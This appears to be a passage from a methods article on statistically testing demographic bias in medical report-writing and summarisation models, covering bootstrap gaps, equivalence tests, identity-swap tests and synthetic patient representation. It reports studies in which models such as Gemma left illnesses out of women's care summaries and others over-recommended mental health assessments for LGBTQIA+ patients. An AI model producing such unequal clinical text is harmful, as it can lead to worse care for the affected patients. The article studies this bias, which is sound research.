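This problem affects the size-weighted deviation less. In the same example, chance would produce a deviation of about 1 point by race, because the smallest groups get little weight.

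### Intervals for a gap

Researchers usually estimate sampling error with the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size, then recompute the gap on that set. They repeat both steps 1,000 times or more and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Bhosale and colleagues found that both the gaps and the equity-scaled scores varied widely. They give three reasons: the gap depends on the two most extreme groups, some groups are small, and the equity-scaled score combines the uncertainty of the gap with that of the average. They report medians because of this variation and advise reading the equity-scaled score together with its interval.

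If the reported gaps are medians over the resamples, they are exaggerated further, because the original sample already contains sampling error and each resample adds about the same amount. A model that performs equally well for all racial groups would then have an expected race gap of roughly 8 points, up from 5.9. LLaVA-Rad's race gap was also about 8 points.

For the same reason, a bootstrap interval for highest minus lowest can't show that a gap exists. Every resample gives a positive gap, so the interval will practically never include zero. With two groups, researchers can avoid this by keeping the sign. With more, they can use the variance between the $K$ group scores and subtract the part that chance should contribute, as Lum and colleagues propose:

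$$\text{corrected variance} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_g (M_g - \tilde{M})^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_g s_g^2,$$

where $\tilde{M}$ is the plain average of the group scores and $s_g$ is the standard error of group $g$. A negative result counts as zero. Inside a bootstrap, the subtraction has to be about twice as large to allow for the added error.

The correction can change the conclusion. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups that a model served equally well, so the true variance between groups was zero. The ordinary 95% intervals never contained zero, while the intervals with the larger subtraction contained it more than 99% of the time. On real income data, the ordinary method indicated that a classifier's true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the corrected method could not rule out that the rate was the same across groups.

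Researchers should also resample patients rather than reports, because several reports on one patient are not independent. This may not matter much. In *RadRef*, whose main test cohort had 498 studies from 361 patients, resampling patients instead of studies changed the width of the intervals by at most 14% and did not change any conclusions. MIMIC-CXR as a whole has more studies per patient, so the effect could be larger there.

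### What a non-significant gap leaves open

Sampling error can also hide a real gap. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* compared UniRG-CXR's inverted RadCliQ scores by sex, age and race. It found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 comparisons and interprets this as "equitable performance across demographics". The largest difference was between White women, who averaged 1.13, and non-White women, who averaged 0.92 (0.22 before rounding).

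The test set had only 200 studies. Whether that is enough depends on the statistical test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. A test at the usual 5% significance level has 80% power if the true difference is 2.8 times its standard error.

The standard error here must be estimated from other sources. On the ReXrank leaderboard, Zhang and colleagues report an inverted RadCliQ of 0.72 ± 0.10 for another model, MedVersa, on a CheXpert Plus set of 200 studies. The ± is a 95% interval, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.72 per study. Yang and colleagues describe the 200 studies as a random sample of the Stanford collection, in which 41% of the images are of women and 56% are of White patients. If UniRG-CXR's scores vary as much as MedVersa's, the power calculation gives the following.

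| Comparison | Approximate number of studies | Observed difference | True difference needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 81 and 119 | −0.01 | 0.29 |
| White and non-white patients | 113 and 87 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| White and non-white women | 46 and 35 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The test had only about an even chance of detecting a racial gap among women equal to 30% of UniRG-CXR's average score, which is about 1.02. If the true difference were 0.22, as observed, the test would have detected it only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 850 studies. The result is compatible with both equal performance for white and non-white women and a large disadvantage for non-white women.

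To show that a gap is small, researchers need an equivalence test. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains how this differs from an ordinary significance test, using insurance as its setting. In an ordinary test, the null hypothesis is that there is no disparity, so a model passes unless there is strong evidence of one. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the disparity is at least $\Delta$, the largest gap one is willing to accept, and the model passes only if there is strong evidence that the disparity is smaller. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

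The 90% interval for UniRG-CXR's difference between women and men would run from about −0.18 to +0.16, so the model would pass with a tolerance of 0.20 but fail with one of 0.10. For White and non-white women, the interval would run from −0.05 to +0.49, and the model would fail with any tolerance below about half its average score. Even if the model served the groups equally well, it would need about 1,800 studies for an 80% chance of passing the comparison by sex at a tolerance of 0.10, and about 4,500 for the comparison by race among women. The developers also tested the model on 2,347 MIMIC-CXR studies, which would have allowed a much stronger test.

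Researchers need to choose the tolerance before they see the results, because almost any model passes if the tolerance is wide enough. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which tested whether eight language models were equivalent, used a tolerance of 5 percentage points and repeated the test at 3 and 7 to see whether the conclusion held. GREEN and RadCliQ seem to have no agreed tolerance. Researchers should base one on a clinical judgment about how much worse a report can be before the difference affects care.

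Equivalence tests are also better for very large test sets. With 100,000 reports split evenly between two groups, a gap of about 0.3 GREEN points would be statistically significant but would hardly matter.

### Testing whether two scores disagree

A claim that two scores disagree needs a test of the disagreement itself. It is a common mistake to infer disagreement because the gap is significant on one score and not on the other. Gaps of 2.0 and 1.9 standard errors are practically the same, even though only the first is significant.

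The gaps must first be on a common scale, because a point of ROUGE is not worth a point of GREEN. One option is to divide each gap by the standard deviation of its text score over all patients:

$$d_k = \frac{M_{A,k} - M_{B,k}}{\sigma_k}, \qquad D = d_1 - d_2,$$

where $k$ is the text score. If lower is better on one of the scores, its sign has to be reversed. Researchers then resample the patients, keeping both scores of each patient together, and recompute $D$ each time. If the 95% interval for $D$ excludes zero, the two scores really do show different gaps.

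Both scores need to come from the same resampled patients because a patient with a difficult X-ray may score low on both, and much of this shared error cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other. With 200 patients in group A and 800 in group B, each standardised gap has a standard error of 0.079. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, $D$ also has a standard error of 0.079, but resampling the scores separately would give 0.112.

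Pooled F1 scores need a different scale because pooling doesn't produce a separate score for each patient. Researchers can recompute F1 from the reports in each resample and express the gap as a percentage of the overall F1. They can do the same for the other score, using its own overall value.

An interval for $D$ can exclude zero even if the scores do not favour opposite groups. Suppose group A is ahead by 0.15 standard deviations on ROUGE and behind by 0.10 on a clinical score. $D$ is 0.25, with an interval of about 0.10 to 0.40, so the gaps differ. But the clinical gap is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so group A could be better on ROUGE and equal on the clinical score.

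Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, recommend treating a reversal as real when the two estimated gaps have opposite signs and each is at least 1.64 standard errors from zero. This threshold is lower than the usual 1.96 because a false claim of reversal requires at least one estimate to be wrong in a particular direction, which happens at most 5% of the time. The threshold needs to be higher only if the estimates are strongly negatively correlated (below about −0.75).

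In the example, ROUGE passes at 1.9 standard errors and the clinical score fails. If Chen and colleagues' 1,341 test cases had the same racial mix as their training data, a reversal between Black and White patients would need a gap of at least 0.12 standard deviations on each score. This test is fairly demanding, so it rarely detects a reversal when both true gaps are close to zero.

One shortcut is to claim a reversal if the two gaps have opposite signs in more than 95% of the resamples. Miller and colleagues show that this is valid for uncorrelated estimates but can have any false positive rate when the estimates are correlated, as two scores of the same reports almost certainly are.

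Studies often use more than two scores, and *Testing Sign Agreement* (Kim, 2026) extends the test to any fixed number of correlated estimates. One version takes the largest positive gap and the largest negative gap, both in standard errors, and uses whichever is smaller in absolute value. If the gaps are +2.5 on BLEU, −1.9 on GREEN and −0.4 on RadGraph-F1, the test compares 1.9 with a threshold that depends on the correlations. A significant result means that at least one score favours one group and at least one favours the other.

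### Many comparisons and very small groups

A study with four text scores and three attributes has 12 gaps to test. If the tests were independent and the model were perfectly fair, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction brings this down to 5% or less. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

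The correction makes real gaps harder to find. With 12 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.004 to count as significant. In the UniRG-CXR data, the true difference between White and non-white women would have to be 0.60, up from 0.45, for the test to have 80% power.

Combining attributes into intersectional groups quickly increases the number of comparisons. Five races, three age bands and two sexes make 30 groups and 435 pairs. In *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) compare each group only with its opposite, such as women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, so each group needs one test. This preserves statistical power, but it leaves out women aged 25 or over and men under 25, so a difference could be due to sex, age or both. They also let users set a minimum group size, and they warn against choosing which groups to test after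 looking at the results.

Some groups are too small for any method. If race, age and sex were independent in Bhosale and colleagues' test set, it would contain about one report on a Hispanic woman under 45. The bootstrap doesn't help. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), its intervals for such groups tend to be off-centre and too narrow, because some outcomes never occur in the resamples. For example, if five patients in a group have a finding and the model misses it in all five, every resample has a miss rate of 100% and the interval has zero width.

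*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a group's disparity that sampling error can't explain. If the interval for the disparity includes zero, the group contributes nothing to the total. This prevents false alarms, but a small group contributes nothing even if the model serves it badly. Anyone who reports such a total should also state the smallest gap the test could have detected in each group. For Hispanic and White patients in the GREEN example, that gap is about 10 points at 80% power, more than a quarter of LLaVA-Rad's average score.

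## Measures that compare texts without a reference

Word-overlap and clinical scores need a reference text, which may not exist or may be worse for one group. An identity-swap test doesn't need one because it compares two generated texts with each other. For example, researchers might compare a summary of Mr Smith's record with a summary of the same record after changing only the patient's identity to Mrs Smith.

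If $m(t)$ is some measure of a text $t$, and $t_i^{a}$ and $t_i^{b}$ are the texts for case $i$ under identities $a$ and $b$, the average difference over $n$ cases is

$$\text{swap difference} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m(t_i^{a}) - m(t_i^{b})\right].$$

Each record appears under both identities, so the diseases are the same for both. Case mix, which makes gaps between real groups harder to interpret, therefore can't cause a difference here.

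Researchers usually compare one or more of the following. The last column gives invented examples of what each comparison can miss.

| Comparison | How it works | Difference it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | A program rates how positive the wording is | "Take one tablet" and "Take two tablets" |
| Topics | Count the words from a list, such as names of illnesses | The same illness, called mild in one text and severe in the other |
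| Readability | A formula based on the length of words and sentences | "Return in one week" and "Return in one month" |
| Similarity | Word overlap or BERTScore between the two texts | A single "no" that reverses a diagnosis |
| Recommended care | Extract the tests, referrals and treatments | The same referral, explained by pain in one text and by anxiety in the other |

A common readability formula, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

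$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

Rickman (2025) points out in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* that a similarity score may detect that summaries differ between men and women without revealing that the men's summaries mention physical disability more.

### Why a swap test and a group gap can disagree

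Suppose a model finds 90% of fractures on images from new scanners and 60% on images from older ones, regardless of who the patient is. A hospital network sends 10% of group A and 70% of group B to sites with older scanners, so the model finds 87% of fractures in group A and 69% in group B. Group B's reports are much worse, but an identity-swap test would show no difference because the model writes the same report whichever identity it is given.

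Suppose a model summarises the records of men and women equally accurately but words them differently. It writes "He is unable to climb stairs" about a man and "She manages well, although she is unable to climb stairs" about a woman with the same record. A clinical score that counts only the stated limitation gives both summaries full marks, so the gap is zero. The swap test shows a difference, which may matter because someone deciding how much home care to offer could conclude that the man needs more.

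The swap test also misses some unequal treatment. If clinicians describe women's pain in more dismissive terms than men's, changing "Mrs" to "Mr" in a woman's record leaves those terms in place, and they appear in the summaries of both versions.

### How much texts differ between runs

Most models generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same record give different texts. This only adds uncertainty to an average difference like the one above, because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out over many cases. It is a bigger problem for distances between texts, because a distance is never negative and so chance differences add up instead of cancelling.

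Researchers therefore need to know how far apart two texts are when the identity stays the same. If $\bar{d}_{ab}$ is the average distance between texts for different identities, and $\bar{d}_{aa}$ and $\bar{d}_{bb}$ are the average distances between repeated runs for each identity, then

$$\text{excess distance} = \bar{d}_{ab} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{d}_{aa} + \bar{d}_{bb}\right).$$

Suppose the distance is 0.30 between one of Mr Smith's summaries and one of Mrs Smith's, 0.28 between two of Mr Smith's, and 0.26 between two of Mrs Smith's. The two same-gender distances average 0.27, which is 0.03 less than the distance between genders, so nine-tenths of the apparent effect of gender is ordinary variation between runs.

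A model's recommendations can also vary between runs on the same record. If it recommends a CT scan in half of its runs, its recommendations will differ in half of all pairs of runs. Counting how often the recommendation changes between the Mr Smith and Mrs Smith versions of a record would therefore make this model look biased, even if it recommends the scan equally often for both. It is better to run each version many times and compare how often the model recommends the scan.

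Switching randomness off makes repeated runs identical, or nearly so, but researchers still need a baseline. Changing one word of the input can lead the model to generate different text, even if the word is irrelevant, such as a surname or a room number. Researchers can measure the effect of irrelevant changes and check whether a change of identity has a larger effect. Another useful control is a version of the input that gives no identity. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) included one for each of 100 emergency cases. Comparing each identity with this version shows whether a difference between two identities comes from a change for one of them or for both.

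### When the text should change

Some differences between the two texts are medically appropriate. A 30-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain should usually get a pregnancy test, and a man should not. A model that left the pregnancy test out of its advice to both would pass a strict swap test but give the woman inadequate advice. Social details can also matter clinically. For example, advice to rest at home and keep a wound dry does not suit a patient who has no home.

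Rickman removed records that would not describe an equivalent situation after the gender swap, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. This keeps the paired records comparable, but the test then can't show how a model handles cases in which gender matters. Rickman calls this an important question for future work.

Another option is to keep such cases and list the acceptable differences in advance. This means deciding which morally decisive factors a stated identity affects. For abdominal pain, the list might allow a pregnancy test for the woman but no difference in pain relief. Clinicians would have to write the list, so the test would then depend on a human standard, but it still wouldn't need a complete reference text for each patient.

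### Summaries of care records

Rickman used 617 records, 361 of them about women, in which London social workers had described the needs of older people. Llama 3 rewrote each record with the gender swapped. Rickman discarded any pair whose versions differed in the number of sentences or, not counting gendered words, in the number of words per sentence. Four models, Llama 3 and Gemma from 2024 and BART and T5 from 2019, then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

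Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women in sentiment, topics or individual words, while those from Google's Gemma showed many. The table counts words in Gemma's summaries.

| Words | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
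| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Physical health terms were about 5% more common for men than for women, and mental health terms about 8% more common. Some individual summaries differed much more than these averages. In one pair, Gemma listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but referred only to the woman's "health complications". It often described men as having a "complex medical history" and women as managing "despite" their limitations. Gemma used the word "text" so often for women because it tended to begin their summaries with a phrase like "The text describes", while it began men's with the person.

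Almost all the extra illnesses in the men's summaries were in the original records. Rickman checked the summaries from all four models for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original record, and found 18 cases in about 1.6 million checks. Gemma was therefore leaving illnesses out of women's summaries rather than adding false ones to men's.

The sentiment results are harder to interpret because the two programs Rickman used, Regard and SiEBERT, produced scores with a correlation of only 0.09. Regard rated longer summaries as more positive, while SiEBERT rated them as more negative. For BART, Regard gave higher scores to summaries about men and SiEBERT to summaries about women, although the Regard result was borderline significant. A researcher who used only one program could have reached either conclusion about BART, depending on which one they chose.

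Both programs rated Gemma's summaries as more positive for women, probably because the summaries left out some of the women's illnesses. Care services allocate help according to need, so a woman with a more positive summary could get less care than a man with the same record. A difference in sentiment isn't enough to tell which group is worse off without reading the texts or counting what they mention.

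Rickman also considered a third sentiment program but dropped it because it gave significantly different scores to the male and female versions of the input records. Those versions differed only in gender, so the program's scores depended on gender. Anyone who uses an automatic measure in a swap test can check for this by scoring the paired inputs before running the model.

Significance tests are also an imperfect guide here. BART used "unwise" 12 times about women and 5 times about men, which could be chance. But in one pair it added that Ms Smith "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" and wrote nothing similar about Mr Smith. A single sentence like that could affect how a social worker treats her.

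The evidence for a gender difference in Gemma's summaries is strong. Rickman found similar patterns in about 400 synthetic records, and several measures agreed. The evidence about harm is weaker, because no social workers made decisions based on the summaries. The study also does not show that Llama 3 is generally free of gender bias. Rickman cites earlier work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

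### Similar wording and different recommendations

Two studies of patient identity published in early 2025 seem to contradict each other. Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, found almost no differences by race. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B a table of information about each of 100 hospital encounters with HIV patients and asked for discharge instructions. Each encounter appeared four times, with the patient listed in turn as African American, Asian, Hispanic White and non-Hispanic White.

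One study compared the texts' sentiment, subjectivity, readability, most frequent words and number of named entities, such as people and organisations. Of 28 tests, one was significant, for GPT-4's named entities (p = 0.047), but one or two would be expected to be significant by chance. No pair of racial groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

The other study looked at recommended care. An early version, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 emergency cases and 23 patient groups, according to its abstract. The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, tested nine models on 1,000 cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). That is about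 six recommendations from each model for each version of a case.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that the models sometimes changed how urgently a patient should be seen, which tests to order and what treatment to give. For some LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. This comparison relies on a judgment of what was clinically indicated, so it shows that the recommendations were excessive, whereas a swap test alone would show only that they differed from those for other patients.

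Differences between the measures could explain the contrast even if the tasks had no effect. None of the measures Hanna and colleagues used would reveal that a model told one patient to see a specialist within a week and another within a month, so their finding is compatible with both equal and quite unequal care. They describe their measures as proxies that may not capture every aspect of bias.

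Their tests also had little power, partly because of the small sample, which they acknowledge, and partly because they treated the four versions of each encounter as if they were about different patients. This loses the main advantage of a swap test. If the scores of two versions have a correlation of 0.9, a test that compares them within each encounter can detect a difference about a third as large as their tests could.

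Their word counts suggest a similar problem. If race had no effect and every word were an independent draw, the test statistic for the ten most frequent words would average 27, but the four models' values were between 6 and 15. The counts were more alike than they would be under those assumptions, probably because nearly every set of HIV instructions repeats the same standard words, so only a large difference would have been significant.

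Gemma's results illustrate how much sample size matters. Rickman had 3,702 pairs of summaries per model, and Gemma's sentiment difference was 3.8 standard errors from zero on Regard and 9.7 on SiEBERT. With 100 pairs and the same variation between summaries, the differences would have been about 0.6 and 1.6 standard errors from zero. Neither would have been significant, and Gemma would have looked as neutral as the models in the HIV study.

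The tasks probably matter as well, because discharge instructions for HIV contain a lot of standard advice, while an emergency case requires the model to choose between options. Hanna and colleagues varied only race and ethnicity, whereas the early version of the emergency study also varied gender identity, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. The most striking published result concerns LGBTQIA+ patients, and a test that varies only race can't show how a model treats them.

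Comparing the follow-up recommended in the HIV instructions by race would be a direct way to tell these explanations apart. Until someone does that, the lack of a difference in sentiment and readability is weak evidence that patients would be treated equally.

### Matched patients instead of swapped identities

Researchers can't swap a patient's identity in an X-ray the way they can in text, by changing a word such as "woman" to "man". Bhosale and colleagues approximated a swap with their matched pairs of real patients. The two patients in each pair had to have the same CheXpert labels and an image similarity above 0.7, calculated from a model's numerical representations of the images. The method compares the scores of the two patients' reports, so it still needs a reference text for each patient.

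The table gives the differences within pairs for LLaVA-Rad and FairLLaVA.

| Attribute | RadGraph-F1, LLaVA-Rad | RadGraph-F1, FairLLaVA | GREEN, LLaVA-Rad | GREEN, FairLLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 13.71 | 6.65 | 24.45 | 23.08 |
| Age | 27.44 | 20.34 | 21.44 | 17.65 |
| Sex | 17.93 | 16.92 | 21.60 | 18.90 |

All six differences within pairs fell, although FairLLaVA had widened the ordinary race gap on GREEN. The size of the improvement again depends on the score. For race, the difference fell by half on RadGraph-F1 but by only 6% on GREEN. For sex, it fell more on GREEN than on RadGraph-F1.

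Ordinary variation between patients could account for much of the remaining 23-point GREEN difference by race. If GREEN scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, the scores of two randomly chosen patients differ by 28 points on average. Matching patients on disease should lower that figure somewhat. Comparing similar patients of the same race would provide the missing baseline, as repeated runs do in a swap test. If the scores of matched White patients also differed by 23 points, race would explain none of the difference.

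### Who appears in generated cases

Models also write about patients who don't exist, for example when a teacher asks for a practice case or a developer needs synthetic records. If the model chooses the patient's race and sex, there is no stated identity to swap. Researchers instead compare the share of generated patients from each group with the real share among people who have the disease:

$$\text{misrepresentation} = P_{\text{generated}} - P_{\text{real}}.$$

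Docking, Li and colleagues (*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2026) applied this to o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked each model to generate American patients with each of 18 conditions, running ten prompts 100 times each, for a total of 36,000 cases across both models. The table shows the median misrepresentation over the 18 conditions, in percentage points. The racial figures don't add up to zero because each is a separate median.

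| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 | +31 |
| Asian | −4.6 | −4.4 |
| Hispanic | −14 | −8.8 |
| White | −8.2 | −21 |
| Women | −27 | −23 |

At least one racial group's share was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and 16 of the 18 with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study of GPT-4 found a median difference of +15 points for Black patients. That study used somewhat different prompts, so the increase suggests, but doesn't prove, that newer models are worse.

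Docking and colleagues suggest that models may write prototypical cases instead of a representative sample. This would explain the results for sex. If 52% of people with a disease are men and a model always picks the more common sex, 100% of its patients will be men. The collection then greatly overrepresents men, even though each case is plausible on its own.

The same rule doesn't explain the results for race. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Records*, studied seven older models on 20 diseases. In their data, about 15% of Americans with hypertension are Black, so a model that always picked the most common group would never generate a Black patient. Yet 77% of the hypertension patients generated by Yi-34B were Black, as were 72% of those generated by Llama 2-13B.

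A more likely explanation is that models confuse how common a disease is in a group with the group's share of patients. Hypertension is more common among Black Americans than among others, but most Americans with hypertension are not Black. If a group makes up 13% of the population and its members are 1.5 times as likely as other people to have a disease, the group accounts for only 18% of patients. Docking and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases. The model used phrases like "more prevalent in" when it chose a patient's identity, without mentioning any figures. Twenty cases are too few to show how common this error is.

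The real share isn't always the right target. Published statistics mostly count people with a diagnosis, so they undercount groups in which doctors often miss the disease. A medical school may also prefer equal numbers from each group, so that students learn to recognise the disease in everyone. Developers who need synthetic data in place of real patients' data have a stronger reason to match the real shares.

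#### Missing data can look like fairness

Huang, Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 records per disease with each model, 140,000 in all. They called the difference between the generated and real shares the "statistical parity difference". The name is confusing because statistical parity usually means demographic parity. Completeness, the share of records that contained all the required details, ranged from 63.4% for Qwen-1.8B to 96.8% for Yi-34B.

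Yi-6B and Qwen-1.8B, the two models with the least complete records, showed a significant gender bias for 14 diseases, compared with 17 or 18 for the other five models. Huang, Wu and colleagues attribute the lower counts mainly to invalid data. Their published percentages reflect this problem because they are calculated from all 1,000 records, including those that state no sex. The table compares these percentages with the shares among records that do state one.

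| Model and disease | No sex stated | Real share | Share of all records | Share of records stating a sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, men with hypertension | 14.3% | 52.2% | 81.0% (+28.8) | 94.5% (+42.3) |
| Yi-34B, men with hypertension | 1.2% | 52.2% | 93.8% (+41.6) | 94.9% (+42.7) |
| Qwen-1.8B, women with lupus | 15.3% | 89.3% | 77.2% (−12.1) | 91.1% (+1.8) |
| Qwen-14B, women with lupus | 1.6% | 89.3% | 97.9% (+8.6) | 99.5% (+10.2) |

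For hypertension, Yi-6B appears much less biased than the larger Yi-34B, but the difference almost disappears when unusable records are excluded. For lupus, Qwen-1.8B appears to under-represent women based on the published figure, but women are slightly over-represented among its usable records.

Invalid records explain why some of the small models' differences look smaller than they are, but they are a less convincing explanation for why these models showed significant bias for fewer diseases. Yi-6B, for example, showed no significant gender bias for rheumatoid arthritis, and women make up 75.3% of its usable records compared with 74.1% of real patients. Qwen-1.8B's proportions of men and women were similarly accurate for colon cancer.

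A study of representation should therefore report how many outputs were unusable and calculate the shares from the usable ones. It should also check whether the model fails more often for some diseases or groups, since excluding the unusable outputs could itself bias the results.

### Questionnaires and stories

Another way to look for bias without a reference text is to give the model a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure stigma, for example by asking how willing someone would be to work with a person who has depression. These questionnaires are quick to use and easy to score, but a model's answers may not predict bias in the medical text it writes.

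A study in *Nature Health*, described in SafetyNews' *AI Chatbots play growing role from hiring to health care* (2026), found that the models did well on stigma questionnaires but badly when they had to continue stories. It used 51 everyday scenarios in English and Chinese, in which a character either was healthy or had a condition such as schizophrenia, depression or AIDS. In the models' stories, having a health condition made highly qualified characters less likely to join a work project and students with excellent grades less likely to receive an award.

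SafetyNews reports that the models were 13 to 17 times as likely to write a negative story about a character with a health condition as about a healthy one. This ratio doesn't show how often negative stories occurred. A ratio of 15 could mean that 30% of stories about characters with a condition were negative, compared with 2% for healthy characters, or 90% compared with 6%. Given the same scenarios, 399 people were up to 23 times as likely to write a negative story about a character with a condition. The models therefore seem less biased than people, but this compares the highest human figure with a range for the models.

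It is debatable what a negative story reveals, because someone who writes that an employer rejected a qualified applicant with schizophrenia may be describing discrimination realistically without approving of it. The contrast between questionnaire answers and stories might partly arise because answering a questionnaire involves saying what is right or what one would do, while writing a story involves guessing what other people would do. Still, a model that predicts failure for a person with schizophrenia in a story could do the same in a summary or a recommendation, where the prediction would do harm whether or not it reflected approval of discrimination.

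Other studies suggest that questionnaires can sometimes reveal stigma through direct questions. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), researchers described a person with a mental health condition to models, asked them questions about that person and found stigma in the answers.

Questionnaire answers and performance on a practical task can also change together. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same material in English and Chinese, and ran every questionnaire item 100 times in each language. On a questionnaire for healthcare workers, GPT-4o's average stigma score was 1.75 in English and 2.20 in Chinese. It detected 46.6% of the conversations that contained stigma in English and 42.8% in Chinese. Qwen3 showed the same general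 pattern. With only two models and two languages, the study doesn't establish that questionnaire scores predict task performance, and some of the lower performance could come from the machine translation of the test conversations.

Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*. They tested how readily ten models link social groups with good or bad qualities without being asked for an opinion. Stronger implicit associations of this kind predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks.

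These findings are compatible with the *Nature Health* study, because a measure of attitudes may rank models or languages correctly and still make all of them look better than they are in use. If so, a low stigma score is a poor reason to trust a model with patients' records.

The stories have a similar limitation, because an invitation to a road trip is very different from a discharge summary. A more realistic test would add schizophrenia to the history of a patient with chest pain and check whether the new summary describes the pain as less serious. But some differences between the two summaries would be appropriate, because certain antipsychotic drugs affect the heart. A clinician would have to decide which ones were justified.

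## Choosing and reporting measures for a given use

A hospital that tests a report-writing model with several measures may get conflicting results about which patients get worse reports. It could publish them all, combine them into one score, rely on the measure closest to the harm it most wants to prevent, or ask experts and patients to judge the texts.

### How well measures of the same bias agree

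Bias measures also disagree outside medicine. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, continue sentence openings about women and men. They divided the average score for texts about women by the average score for texts about men, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The table shows the ratios from four scoring programs on two sets of sentence openings.

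| Program | Openings from Wikipedia | Short templates |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Detoxify | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| Toxicity, Perspective API | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, VADER | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 0.98 | 1.39 |

On the Wikipedia openings, one toxicity program rated the texts about women 83% more toxic than those about men, and the other rated them 15% less toxic. The two toxicity programs agreed on the templates, but both sentiment programs reversed direction between the Wikipedia openings and the templates.

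*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between fairness measures for Llama 3.1 8B. The model classified reviews as positive or negative, and the "groups" were reviews that did or did not mention a topic such as food. The difference in F1 correlated at −0.6 with the difference in equal opportunity, which compares how often the model recognises positive reviews in each group, and at −0.83 with a measure of individual fairness. Topics that looked more biased on F1 therefore tended to look less biased on the other two measures.

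But each correlation rests on only six topics, and a rank correlation over six points has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. For a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between the first two measures was +0.26. These results are a reason not to assume that fairness measures agree, but they don't establish that any two systematically conflict.

A measure can also fail to predict bias in actual use. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested seven models for stereotypes about gender and occupation. Three tests were abstract, such as deciding whether "she" refers to the physician or the secretary in a sentence. The other three used realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. The least biased model on an abstract test was also the least biased on a realistic task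 no more often than expected by chance. Results on the realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other, so Lum and colleagues recommend evaluating each use separately. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a hospital would be unwise to infer anything about its discharge summaries from a general bias benchmark.

Results may be more consistent within one task. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports that 11 models rated job applicants who were women or racial minorities slightly higher than White men, even when researchers changed the prompts or removed the interview transcripts.

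### Publish, combine or choose

Akyürek and colleagues recommend publishing many results in a grid, where each row is a set of prompts with particular settings and each column is a measure. They also recommend having people rate a sample of the texts as a check. The grid makes it harder for a developer to publish only the flattering measure, and lets readers with different priorities find the result they care about. For example, because Chen and colleagues published both word overlap and CheXpert scores, readers can see that the two measures can favour opposite racial groups.

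A hospital has to decide whether to use the model, and a grid with gaps in both directions doesn't settle that. A grid also gives every measure the same space, even the poor ones. RadGraph-F1's column would look as authoritative as any other, although the measure hardly agreed with radiologists at all on one set of real model output.

A combined score can hide differences between groups. If group A is ahead by 0.15 standard deviations on ROUGE and behind by 0.15 on a clinical score, the average gap is zero, and the model looks fair even if it misses more disease in group A. Averaging can reduce random error if the measures are all imperfect readings of the same thing, but word overlap and missed diagnoses are different things. A combined score does give a single answer, and its designers have to state how much each component counts.

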